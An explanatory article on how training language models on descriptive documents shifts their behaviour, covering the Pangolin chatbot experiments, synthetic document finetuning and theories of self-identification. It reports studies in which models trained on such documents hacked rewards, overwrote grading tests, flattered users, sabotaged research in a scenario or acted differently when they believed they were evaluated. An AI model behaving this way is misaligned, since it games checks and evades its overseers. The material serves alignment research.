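# Why training a language model on descriptions of behaviour changes what it does

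## What happens when a model is trained on descriptions of behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, some of which describes how people, companies and machines, including AI systems, behave. Experiments since 2023 have shown that such descriptions can change how the model behaves as well as what it knows. For example, a model trained on many statements that a certain chatbot replies in German will sometimes reply in German when asked to speak as that chatbot, even though its training contained no examples of the chatbot doing so. Quite often, though, the model can recite the description accurately but still behaves as it did before, which makes the effect hard to explain.

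Descriptive text is training text that states how someone or something behaves without showing the behaviour. A demonstration is a training example that shows the behaviour. For example, "Pangolin answers in German" is descriptive text, while an English question followed by Pangolin's German reply is a demonstration. Transfer is a change in what the model does that results from training on descriptive text.

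### How developers train a model

The basic operation is next-token prediction. The model reads the opening of a document and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it turns input into output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a document of *n* predicted tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

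L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | all tokens before tᵢ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token tᵢ. The formula does not refer to behaviour. Training on the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" makes that sentence, and others like it, more probable. It is much less obvious why this training should make an answer in German more probable, since the sentence is in English and contains no answer.

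Developers train language models in several stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent case in unusual detail. Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The team's largest model, with roughly 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Midtraining followed, with the same objective but about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The term "midtraining" is fairly new and people use it loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training.

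Post-training turns the text predictor, known until then as a base model, into an assistant. One main method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

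Models mostly see descriptive text early in training and mostly learn how an assistant should act later. The boundary is blurring. For example, the K2 Team was already including records of AI agents at work in midtraining. The distinction still matters here because experiments on transfer add their documents at different stages. Some train a base model on them, and a few of those then add post-training. Others start from a model that has already been trained to act as an assistant. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so they fine-tune an existing model on their own documents, meaning they train it a little further.

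### The chatbot that answers in German

To act on a description it saw in training, a model must use information that is absent from the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model can see as it answers. He gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989, it has presumably combined two remembered facts inside the network. Definitions vary, and Evans notes that one often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or just memorised the answer.

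Berglund, Stickland and colleagues reported the founding experiment on behaviour in *Taken out of context* (September 2023). They were worried that papers describing safety tests end up in pretraining data. A model that could use those papers might pass a test the first time it encountered it, without being safe. To study this ability on a small scale, they invented seven chatbots with animal names, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin replies in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, with no demonstrations of the seven habits in the data. They then gave the model a prompt stating that Pangolin had received a certain input, followed by "Pangolin:", and let it continue. An answer in German scored one point and anything else scored zero. They tested each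 chatbot on 100 questions.

The plain version, which used one sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times, failed. The 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020) scored at most 6% on average over the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. More passes over the same sentences did not help, and one pass did slightly better than five.

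Paraphrasing the descriptions raised accuracy to 17%. In ordinary pretraining data a fact turns up in many wordings, so the team had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, some of them closer to advertising copy ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the task. They also tried adding demonstrations for three other chatbots that were not part of the test, since these might teach the model the general lesson that descriptions of chatbots predict what chatbots do. The demonstrations had no measurable effect without paraphrases, but with paraphrases, they raised average accuracy to 37% under the team's main prompt. Diluting the dataset with ordinary web text, up to 80% of the total, reduced accuracy only slightly.

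Quokka answers everything with a fixed sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest, and the descriptions contain that sentence, so the model can get full marks on Quokka by reciting it. That alone would add 14 points to the average across the seven tasks, so a model that scores 17% may do little else. The 37% is better evidence, because in that result the largest model also got 70% on opposites and 60% on calling codes, and it couldn't have copied those answers from a description. It scored zero on German.

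Larger models scored higher. Under the main prompt, with both paraphrases and the extra demonstrations, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Part of the gain comes from larger models being better at the tasks, since they also improve when the description is in the prompt. But scores were consistently higher with the description in the prompt than with the description only in training. Even the smallest models learned to answer perfectly when asked, in wording they had not met in training, what a given chatbot does, but they mostly failed to act on the description themselves.

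Berglund and colleagues also made the test harder by leaving the chatbot's name out of the prompt. Some training documents said that a fictitious company called Latent had released Pangolin, others said that Pangolin answers in German, and none mentioned both Latent and German. The prompt referred only to Latent's AI assistant, or to an assistant with a certain technical feature. To succeed, the model had to combine two documents, and the one describing the habit shared no keyword with the prompt. The best model scored 9%. Surprisingly, under one prompt wording the GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs. With the main prompt, the largest of them had scored zero on the German task even in the easier version of the experiment.

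One more experiment in the same work bears on what a description can do while it seems to be doing nothing. The team took LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta, fine-tuned one copy on the full set of descriptions and another on the same set minus those of Pangolin, and then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was

R = sentiment + 10 · (1 if the reply is in German, otherwise 0)

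with sentiment running from 0 to 1. The prompts were in English and never mentioned German. The copy without the Pangolin descriptions learned to write gushing reviews, levelled off at a reward of about 0.95 and never found the larger prize. The other copy was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps and earned 9.16. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model occasionally does, and the descriptions had apparently made German replies just common enough to be found. So a description with hardly any visible effect can still settle which way later training goes.

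### How fragile the result was

Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tried seven prompt formats on the largest model and got averages from 5% to 42%. *Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, an AI Alignment Forum post about a rerun of the experiment, reports that the model often named its task before doing it, writing something like "the calling code is" before the number. Once the model has written "calling code", it can supply the number from ordinary knowledge. Counting only answers that went straight to the result cut accuracy from 34% to 17%, but adding a few examples of the desired format to the prompt brought it back up, so the model may have lost some accuracy by misunderstanding the format. Less conventional paraphrases, including poems and mock reports, raised accuracy on the German task from 0% to 20%.

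Zühlke, Kudenko and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, repeated the experiment on newer models and removed some of the help. They trained on one chatbot at a time, without demonstrations from any other, and hid 200 descriptions among 49,800 ordinary instructions that the model saw once each. They offer a reason why so little text could matter. The loss formula above divides by the length of the document, so each token of a 25-token description pulls harder on the weights than each token of a long instruction. (This holds only where the training code averages within each document before averaging across them.)

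They then tested the same trained models with two kinds of prompt. One used the chat format of the instructions, with a system message telling the model that it was, say, Raccoon, followed by a user's input. The other was a line of plain text in the style of the descriptions, stating that Raccoon had received an input and leaving the reply for the model to complete. The table compares their results for Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, with the GPT-3 scores from 2023.

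| Chatbot | Described habit | GPT-3 175B (Berglund and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, chat format (Zühlke and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, description format (Zühlke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | recites a fixed sentence | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Raccoon | gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 92% |
| Aardvark | gives a country's calling code | 60% | 20% | 69% |
| Kakapo | picks the name out of a text | 10% | 0% | 64% |
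| Narwhal | labels sentiment | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Pangolin | replies in German | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | answers wrongly | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The Mistral figures are the best of four ways of sampling an answer, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance, and the GPT-3 model had the benefit of demonstrations from other chatbots. Still, a jump from 0% to 92% in the same network is hard to dismiss. A model may fail to act on a description in one format but readily act on it in another, so a single failed test proves little about what the training did. Pangolin's German remains hard to elicit. In the main experiments, Zühlke and colleagues got it more than 1% of the time only after replacing a letter in the chatbot's name with a rare Ethiopic character, which apparently gave the network a more distinctive label to associate with the habit. Halving the number of descriptions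 eliminated every behaviour except giving calling codes and the fixed sentence.

### When descriptions and demonstrations disagree

In all these cases, no other training text was about what Pangolin does, so nothing contradicted the descriptions. A deployed assistant's post-training, however, contains thousands of demonstrations of how to behave, and a description in pretraining may contradict them. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested what happens when the two conflict.

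They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a model that had already had post-training, on short exchanges in which the assistant refused questions about ailing body parts and answered questions about broken objects. A question about an infected ear got "Sorry"; one about a broken chair got "Sure". Certain body parts and objects never appeared in these exchanges. For those, the training data held only descriptions, in 200 phrasings, stating that the assistant should answer or should refuse. The measure was how far the descriptions moved the model relative to a copy trained on the demonstrations alone:

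effect = s · [ log( p(Sure) / p(Sorry) ) with descriptions − log( p(Sure) / p(Sorry) ) without ]

The sign s is +1 if the description favours answering and −1 if it favours refusing, so a positive effect always means a move in the described direction. The effect averaged 0.58 over 20 runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise in the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. By the ordinary conversion, 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a 1% chance only to just under 2%, a change nobody using the model would notice.

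The effect was still real, and Meinke and Evans's second task gave some evidence that it involved meaning. In this task, models wrote profiles of schoolteachers. In the demonstrations, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse, while the descriptions stated that the opposite pattern held in a country missing from the demonstrations. To test whether the model was merely linking the word "female" to the word "Italy" because it had seen them together, Meinke and Evans rewrote the descriptions to avoid the words "male" and "female", or to name only cities. In a further check, the descriptions named countries but the prompts named capital cities. For the largest GPT-3 model, the effect fell from 0.52 to 0.35, 0.22 and 0.31 respectively. If the model were only matching words, we would not expect any effect to remain.

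Model size mattered less than the chatbot experiment had suggested. In the teacher task, the effect rose only from 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.52 in the largest, which is about 400 times bigger. The newer Llama-2 7B showed a larger effect than any of the GPT-3 models, at 1.46. When demonstrations and descriptions conflicted, the demonstrations kept most of their influence at every model size.

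### Synthetic document training

The need for many wordings shaped synthetic document training, the method that most later studies use. Papers usually call it synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. It means training a model further on machine-written articles, posts and reports that assert a chosen claim. A typical pipeline begins with a long account of a world in which the claim is true. A language model condenses the account into a few key facts. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might naturally mention the fact, comes up with ideas for particular documents of each kind, and writes those documents. In some versions it also revises them. The documents can total tens of millions of tokens. Researchers then train the target model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

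Such a corpus is far closer than 300 rewrites of one sentence to the way a model would encounter a real fact, in passing and surrounded by other text. Training on one also seems to work for factual claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that this method often, though not always, gives a model what they regard as genuine beliefs, while prompting and direct editing of the network do not. Developers now use the method on their own products. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described training on documents about the principles Claude should follow as one of three steps in aligning Claude.

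### A realistic trait: reward hacking

In January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested the method on reward hacking. This was the first test on a trait that developers worry about, rather than a harmless one like answering in German. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a task's measure while defeating the task's purpose, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its code so that they always pass. Hu and colleagues presented the study as preliminary.

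Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two training corpora about Claude. The anti-hacking corpus was based on four claims: Claude puts the user's intent first, it never hacks rewards, Anthropic's training environments are secure against hacking, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. The pro-hacking corpus was based on the four opposite claims, including that Claude will always hack when it gets the chance, plus three more about why anything that maximises reward ends up hacking. Neither corpus contained a demonstration. The two corpora used words related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, and much more often than Wikipedia does, so a difference between the resulting models would be hard to attribute to vocabulary.

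The pro-hacking corpus was longer than the other, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, because of the three extra facts. Each model was trained on its documents three times. Hu and colleagues tested the models partway through training to check whether the difference in length mattered. Changes appeared at the first checkpoint, after about 14 million tokens, and most of the change in hacking had happened by about 59 million, well before the end of either corpus.

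The main test used machine-written office tasks that tempt a model to cheat a little, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults, or listing political donors when the list is judged only on its length and the donors' wealth. The model could think in a scratchpad, which it was told nobody would oversee, and the prompt included a few examples of honest work. A second language model judged whether each answer met a written criterion for hacking, and separately whether the scratchpad contained reasoning about maximising reward. Some criteria were vague (one asked about pretentious language), so even a well-behaved model would sometimes meet them, and the starting rates of 4% to 5% should not be taken as a measure of real cheating.

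| Model and measure | Before | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

XL was the most capable of a series of experimental base models labelled by size, and Haiku is the base of a small commercial Claude model. In both, the amount of hacking changed in the direction the documents described. If the subject matter alone had caused the change, the two corpora should have changed it in the same direction.

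The results for reasoning are less clear. Training on the anti-hacking documents also increased discussion of reward in the scratchpad, and Hu and colleagues judged the increase to be genuine in the XL model. They attribute it to some of those documents presenting obedience to the user as the best way to maximise reward, which still leads the model to reason about reward.

The series had two exceptions. The pro-hacking documents did not raise hacking in the L model, which Hu and colleagues cannot explain. The anti-hacking documents did not lower it in the S model, and here they suspect the model was simply incompetent, since 10% to 15% of its answers were off task with or without the documents. Where the documents did work, the effects were modest compared with what the text describes. The pro-hacking corpus states without qualification that Claude always hacks when it can, but a model trained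 on three passes of it hacked in about one answer in eleven.

The change carried over to other tasks. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku versions a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, so that they could hold a conversation without being taught any values. The pro-hacking version then gave more answers that flattered a user's stated politics, and the anti-hacking version gave fewer. The pro-hacking version also became more deceptive in the office tasks. In coding problems whose grading code had an obvious hole, it tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the anti-hacking version. Only the pro-hacking version ever succeeded (0.03%). These rates are tiny, but nothing in the documents had shown the model how to overwrite a test.

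### What remained after realistic post-training

Hu and colleagues next trained the Haiku models in ways closer to how a commercial assistant is trained. They used supervised learning on conversations between a human and an assistant for some models, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers for others. They tried several variants of each method.

The worst behaviour largely disappeared. Overwriting of tests fell to zero, or within error of zero, under every variant. The extra deception also disappeared, except under open-scratchpad reinforcement learning, where a little deceptive reasoning remained (1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents).

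The milder effects were more persistent but less consistent, and those that remained were much weaker than before post-training. The pro-hacking models still hacked slightly more often after every kind of post-training, though Hu and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be chance. The anti-hacking models still hacked less after reinforcement learning but showed no difference after supervised learning. The documents had no significant effect on political flattery after supervised learning on the production data. After the other kinds of post-training, one corpus or the other still had an effect, but the researchers could find no pattern.

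Supervised learning erased more than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised learning trains the model on text from other sources, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own samples, which the documents have already influenced. They expect a full commercial pipeline, which applies both in turn, to erase even more.

A further experiment suggests that later training does not fully erase the effect of the documents. After training on the documents, some models received supervised training in helpfulness, and all of them then reasoned little about reward. Hu and colleagues next trained these models in a toy environment that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. All of them came to hack more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. As with Pangolin and the film reviews, the description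 had stayed in the network without showing in the model's behaviour, and it affected how the model responded to a later incentive.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge their study's main weakness. They trained the models on a huge amount of text about one subject, all in one block at the end of pretraining, which made the claims far more prominent than anything in a natural corpus. The training also made the models somewhat less capable in general. Both this study and the chatbot experiment are now of historical interest, since larger tests have followed on newer models and a wider range of traits.

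### Six explanations

The pro-hacking corpus describes Claude's character, the weaknesses of Anthropic's training environments and the logic of maximising reward. A model might respond to any of these, and the results do not show which. Researchers have proposed six kinds of explanation for such findings.

The self-identification account is that training on a description changes a model's behaviour because the model takes the text to be about itself. The simulator account is that the model treats the text as evidence about a character, most often the Assistant whose turns it writes when it talks to a user, and predicts what that character would do. According to the instruction account, the model obeys a remembered description much as it would obey the same words in a prompt. According to the belief account, the text changes what the model believes, and the model then acts on the new belief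 in pursuit of aims it already had. A fifth account attributes the new behaviour to a simple shift in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode what it is processing. The salience account is that the change comes from the topic of the text, or from examples embedded in it, and not from what the text asserts.

Any of the six explanations can be made to fit a success after the result is known. It is harder to explain why the L model read about hacking but hacked no more than before, or why the GPT-3 models could state Pangolin's habit but still answered in English. An explanation is more credible if researchers can use it to predict where transfer should fail.

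## Does the model take the text to be about itself?

The claim that a model takes a description to be about itself could mean two different things, and each predicts failure in different cases.

In the strong form, the model learns from its documents that a certain system behaves in a certain way, represents itself as that system, and then acts to match. Without the second step, the description remains a fact about another system, so the strong form rules out transfer from text about others. It would also explain why a model that has learned to recite a description of Pangolin can still ignore it, because the model does not represent itself as Pangolin.

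The weak form needs no self. Training links a name to a behaviour, and reading or producing the name then makes the behaviour more likely. For a name *n* and a behaviour *b*, the weak form claims that after training

p(b | a prompt with n) > p(b | the same prompt without n)

and that the probability on the right is no higher than it was before training. So it rules out transfer when the name is absent. Whose name it is makes no difference. There is one loophole. An assistant has usually learned its own name in post-training, and that name may be active inside the network even when the prompt omits it. The cleanest tests of the weak form therefore use names that the model does not already have.

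### Documents that name the model

In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, on documents that described Llama Nemotron as adding type hints to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. (Type hints are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds.) *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

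The strong form fits this result well. The documents name the model under test, and the habit depends on a condition, so the model has to apply a rule to its own situation. But a link between the name and the conditional habit would produce the same code, provided that the model's name is active when it answers as the Assistant. To find out whether it matters that the model takes the text to be about itself, one has to train it on descriptions of some other system.

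In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden bad habits to test auditing tools. They invented a model called PRISM-4 and gave it 14 habits, including constant flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. For each habit, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers saw PRISM-4 show it, and trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on them. The documents were enough to produce the habit when the prompt told the model to be PRISM-4 but did not mention the habit.

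Llama is not PRISM-4, so the strong form, read strictly, should have predicted no effect. A defender can reply that the prompt supplied that identity and the model adopted it. That's fair, but it removes most of the strong form's distinctive content, because the same sentence in the prompt supplies both the identity and the name.

### With and without the name

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) generated 164,470 documents, about 90 million tokens, on a fictional company whose X100 models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on these documents, then counted how often it produced the sign. One condition had no added system prompt, and another added a single sentence saying that the model belonged to the X100 series.

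| Test set | Original model, no name | Trained model, no name | Trained model, told it is an X100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.3% | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.0% | 89.4% | 99.9% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.0% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| SG-Bench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.9% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
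| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 0.0% | 7.7% | 14.8% |

In the first three rows, the sign appears in most answers even though the name is absent. This may not refute the weak form, because the documents were only the first stage of training. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that would use the sign without discussing evaluations in its reasoning, so they then trained it on 5,000 edited answers, followed by about 32,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The answers they rewarded used § on benchmark questions but not in replies to ordinary users, and some of the examples had no added system prompt. These demonstrations could have taught the model to produce the sign when its name is absent, regardless of what it had learned from the documents.

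The lower rows are more useful because the model rarely used the sign there without the name. Adding the name raised the rate from 0.5% to 18.9% on the safety questions and from 2.6% to 11.7% on the harmful requests with hints. Either a link to the name or an identity picked up from the prompt would produce these increases.

Donnelly and colleagues also examined the model before the demonstrations, again telling it that it was an X100. Its reasoning mentioned "X100" in 59% of cases and the § sign in 56%, and it often debated at length whether the prompt was an evaluation and whether it should therefore add the sign. The model apparently recalled what X100 models do and considered whether the rule applied to it, which doesn't look like a reflex triggered by a word. Of all the results here, this comes closest to the strong form, with the reasoning written out in plain language. However, the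 prompt had told the model that it was an X100, so it did not have to work that out.

### Taking the name Claude away

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 behaves differently under another name. The model had learned good conduct under the name Claude, though mostly in ordinary chat. They placed it in a fictional scenario that gives an AI agent the chance to sabotage cancer research, and varied only the agent's name, using either Claude or another name chosen at random. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, but it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

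Kutasov and colleagues think that a new name detaches the model from the character shaped by safety training, and that the model then reverts to the behaviour its pretraining data would lead one to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. The test shows that a name can bring behaviour with it, as the weak form requires. But much of the behaviour associated with the name Claude came from post-training, so the test isn't an example of transfer from descriptive text. The rate was also still high under the name Claude, which shows that a name can be present without bringing all the behaviour associated with it.

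They made another observation that is harder on the strong form. After training models on documents about Claude's principles, they asked some questions in two ways, once about what Claude thinks and once about what "you" think. The answers differed. The gap persisted when later training included good examples of the Assistant answering in line with those principles, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully attach to the Claude persona. If reading the text had simply told the model about itself, the two questions should get the same answer. The weak form predicts a gap, since only one of the questions contains the name. (These were stated beliefs, however, and a model may state one thing and do another.)

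### From the behaviour back to the name

The experiments so far tested whether a model that had a name would show the behaviour associated with it. A model that really places itself among the systems it has read about should also be able to do the reverse and tell which system it is from a record of its own answers. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn.

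They took Pangolin and Albatross from the 2023 experiment and added a third chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with a vowel. They expanded five questions and answers about each chatbot to 300, again with no examples of the behaviour, and fine-tuned the two GPT models on them.

In each test conversation, the assistant had already given some sample answers in the style of one chatbot. The next message asked the assistant what its name was and how it behaved. The conversation didn't mention any of the chatbots, so the model had to use what it had learned in training to connect a few German answers to the name Pangolin. The team ran 100 conversations for each number of sample answers.

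GPT-4o succeeded with Pangolin, calling itself by that name 49% of the time with no sample answers and at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers. Axolotl, the next most common name, came up in fewer than 1% of those replies. GPT-4o failed on the other two chatbots, and seeing answers full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

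The success is limited because some of the training questions already described a behaviour and asked for the chatbot's name. One asked which chatbot would suit a user who wants German. Training had therefore directly taught the link from the words "replies in German" to "Pangolin", but GPT-4o still had to connect actual German text to that description.

Before it had seen any evidence, the model gave Pangolin's name as its own 49% of the time, even though the published training examples all refer to the chatbots in the third person. This could be an example of the strong form. A simpler explanation is that the model had just learned to answer questions about chatbots with one of three names, and when asked for a chatbot's name, it gave the most likely one.

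Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, and these roughly match reasoning about identity and a mere link. The network might first infer a description from the answers ("these are in German") and then look up which chatbot fits it. Or training might have pulled the internal representations of the name and the description so close together that activating one activates the other:

‖φ(name) − φ(description)‖ < ε

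where φ gives the vector that stands for a piece of text inside the network and ε is a small distance. The two mechanisms should come apart on harder questions. A model that reasons in steps could say which chatbot would *not* have written the answers, or whether it is named after an amphibian. A model with only an association could not.

### Easier to train, but not because of the name

Their second experiment tested whether descriptions make a behaviour easier to train in. They used Axolotl because its habit comes in degrees. They collected answers to 1,000 questions, sorted them by the share of words beginning with a vowel, and fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o in seven rounds of 50 answers each. The first round used answers at 30% to 40%, and the last used those above 90%. Only one copy had first learned the chatbot descriptions.

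The copy trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the copy without them took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The GPT-4o result resembles the 2023 film-review result, but the control is weaker here because it was trained on no descriptions, whereas the 2023 control was trained on descriptions of every other chatbot. Imran and colleagues note that the description training also made answers shorter, and they do not know how that affected the results.

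After each round they also asked the model for its name. If it learned the habit faster because it had concluded that it was Axolotl, it should have used the name more often as it showed the habit more often. Both increased at first, but the model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, while the sharp rise in vowels began only at round four. Its use of the name fell after round two, apart from a brief recovery at round five, and by round six was below where it had started.

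Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have been forgetting its earlier training, as networks often do. That could explain the lost name, but the habit still no longer depended on the model's ability to say whose habit it was. An inference about identity may have helped at the beginning, but it wasn't needed to keep the behaviour going.

### Text about somebody else

The strong form rules out any effect from text about others, but there is now good evidence of such effects. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short stories about human characters. In one experiment, a character helps a colleague with either a spreadsheet or a personal crisis. The character gives good advice in both cases and never states a preference, but the narration hints at one, for example by describing fingers that pause over the keyboard when spreadsheets come up. The researchers generated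 the dialogue first and added the narration afterwards.

The team trained Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 4,000 such stories and then asked it to choose between tasks. After neutral stories, it chose the spreadsheet task 43% of the time. This rose to 66% when the characters seemed to like spreadsheets and fell to 16% when they seemed to dislike them. The preference spread to tasks not in the stories. For example, the model trained on characters who seemed to like spreadsheets also chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films more often.

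None of the characters in these stories are AIs, and the model continued to identify as an AI. The characters' names changed from story to story and the test questions were unrelated to them, so the result is also a problem for the weak form. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about humans.

One reservation is that most of the other stories in this work show the behaviour being carried out, so they are closer to demonstrations than to descriptions. The spreadsheet stories are the best case because no character in them turns down a task. Another reservation is that the model wrote the stories in the Assistant's own turn during training, which may have tied them to the Assistant more closely than a document would. In related experiments, a base model trained on stories as plain documents gave broadly similar results, though the effect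 was much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

Two other studies found that the effects of training carry over from one role to another. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to play an ordinary person talking to a counsellor and to react as someone with a certain belief would, such as the belief that they are worthless. The belief was still detectable under a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. This training used demonstrations, but the model gave them in the role of somebody else. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) depict AIs in general, and in the tests the model was told only that it was an AI. The strong form can fit that result if "I am this system" is loosened to "I am one of these", but it's hard to see how it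 could be loosened far enough to include an office worker who dislikes spreadsheets.

### Is there a self to identify with?

The strong form also requires the model to have some representation of itself that a description can be linked to. Post-trained models seem to have something like this. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some of them can recognise text they wrote, whereas base models cannot. Its own experiments gave a model various personas and asked which texts each persona would claim as its own. The model made these judgements relative to the Assistant, and none of 22 substitutes could serve as the reference point instead.

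Models know rather little about themselves, though. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described their own behaviour consistently, but that a model's descriptions predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. The paper suggests this is because models have learned a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from text about them. If so, a model trained on a description of one particular system may have little knowledge specific to itself to connect with that description.

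The bigger difficulty is that the GPT-3 models that acted on descriptions of chatbots in 2023 were base models, which on this evidence should have had no self to match to Pangolin. The later replication on Mistral-7B is also a problem, because telling the model that it was Raccoon worked far worse than writing about Raccoon in the third person. The weak form doesn't explain that difference either, since both prompts contained the name.

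### An experiment that would separate the two forms

None of these results requires the strong form. The type hints and the reasoning about X100 are compatible with it, but a name, or an identity given in the prompt, could also explain both. The strong form is wrong as a general account of transfer, because text about other people also changes what the Assistant does. The weak form explains the experiments with named chatbots better, but it doesn't explain the results with stories.

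The strong form could still be right about some cases, and an experiment could test this. Researchers would invent a model called, say, Tamarin, and train an existing assistant on documents describing one of Tamarin's habits. They would then train one copy of that assistant on a few hundred short exchanges teaching it that it is Tamarin, and another copy on equally many teaching it that Tamarin is a rival company's product. Neither set would mention the habit, and both would use the name equally often. The test prompts would either omit the name or mention it in passing, for instance in a remark that a colleague has read about Tamarin.

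| What the copy has learned | Test prompt | Strong form predicts the habit? | Weak form predicts the habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Tamarin | no name | yes | no, unless the name is active internally |
| It is Tamarin | name in passing | yes | yes |
| Tamarin is a rival | no name | no | no |
| Tamarin is a rival | name in passing | no | yes |

The last row matters most because the name is present but the identity is explicitly denied. An easier first step would be to take the X100 model from before its demonstrations and run it without the sentence about X100. If § still appeared, neither a name in the prompt nor a demonstration could explain it.

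Even if the Tamarin experiment clearly supported the strong form, one ambiguity would remain. The copy that has learned "I am Tamarin" has also learned that the Assistant, the character whose turns it writes, is Tamarin, so it might show the habit because it is predicting what that character would do.

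## Is the model predicting how a described character would act?

To continue a novel, an interview or a forum argument, a language model has to predict what particular people would say and do, and it has learned to do this for many characters. On the simulator account, the Assistant is one more such character, and the model uses a description of it to predict how the Assistant would act. This does not require the model to have any view of itself.

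### From inferred authors to simulated characters

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer properties of the agent likely to have written a passage, and that its representation of those properties then affects what it writes next. Given the first half of an angry letter, for example, the model would represent the writer as angry and continue accordingly. Andreas was disagreeing with the common argument that a model trained only on text cannot represent what writers wanted or believed, because documents don't directly record these things.

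In September 2022, a writer using the name janus took the idea further in an essay called *Simulators*. *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that early writers on AI safety had mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal unaided, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT is instead a simulator, which differs from the characters it produces roughly as the laws of physics differ from animals. The same laws govern a hunting wolf and a falling rock, and they have no goals of their own. On this view, a character in the model's text can have goals that the model lacks.

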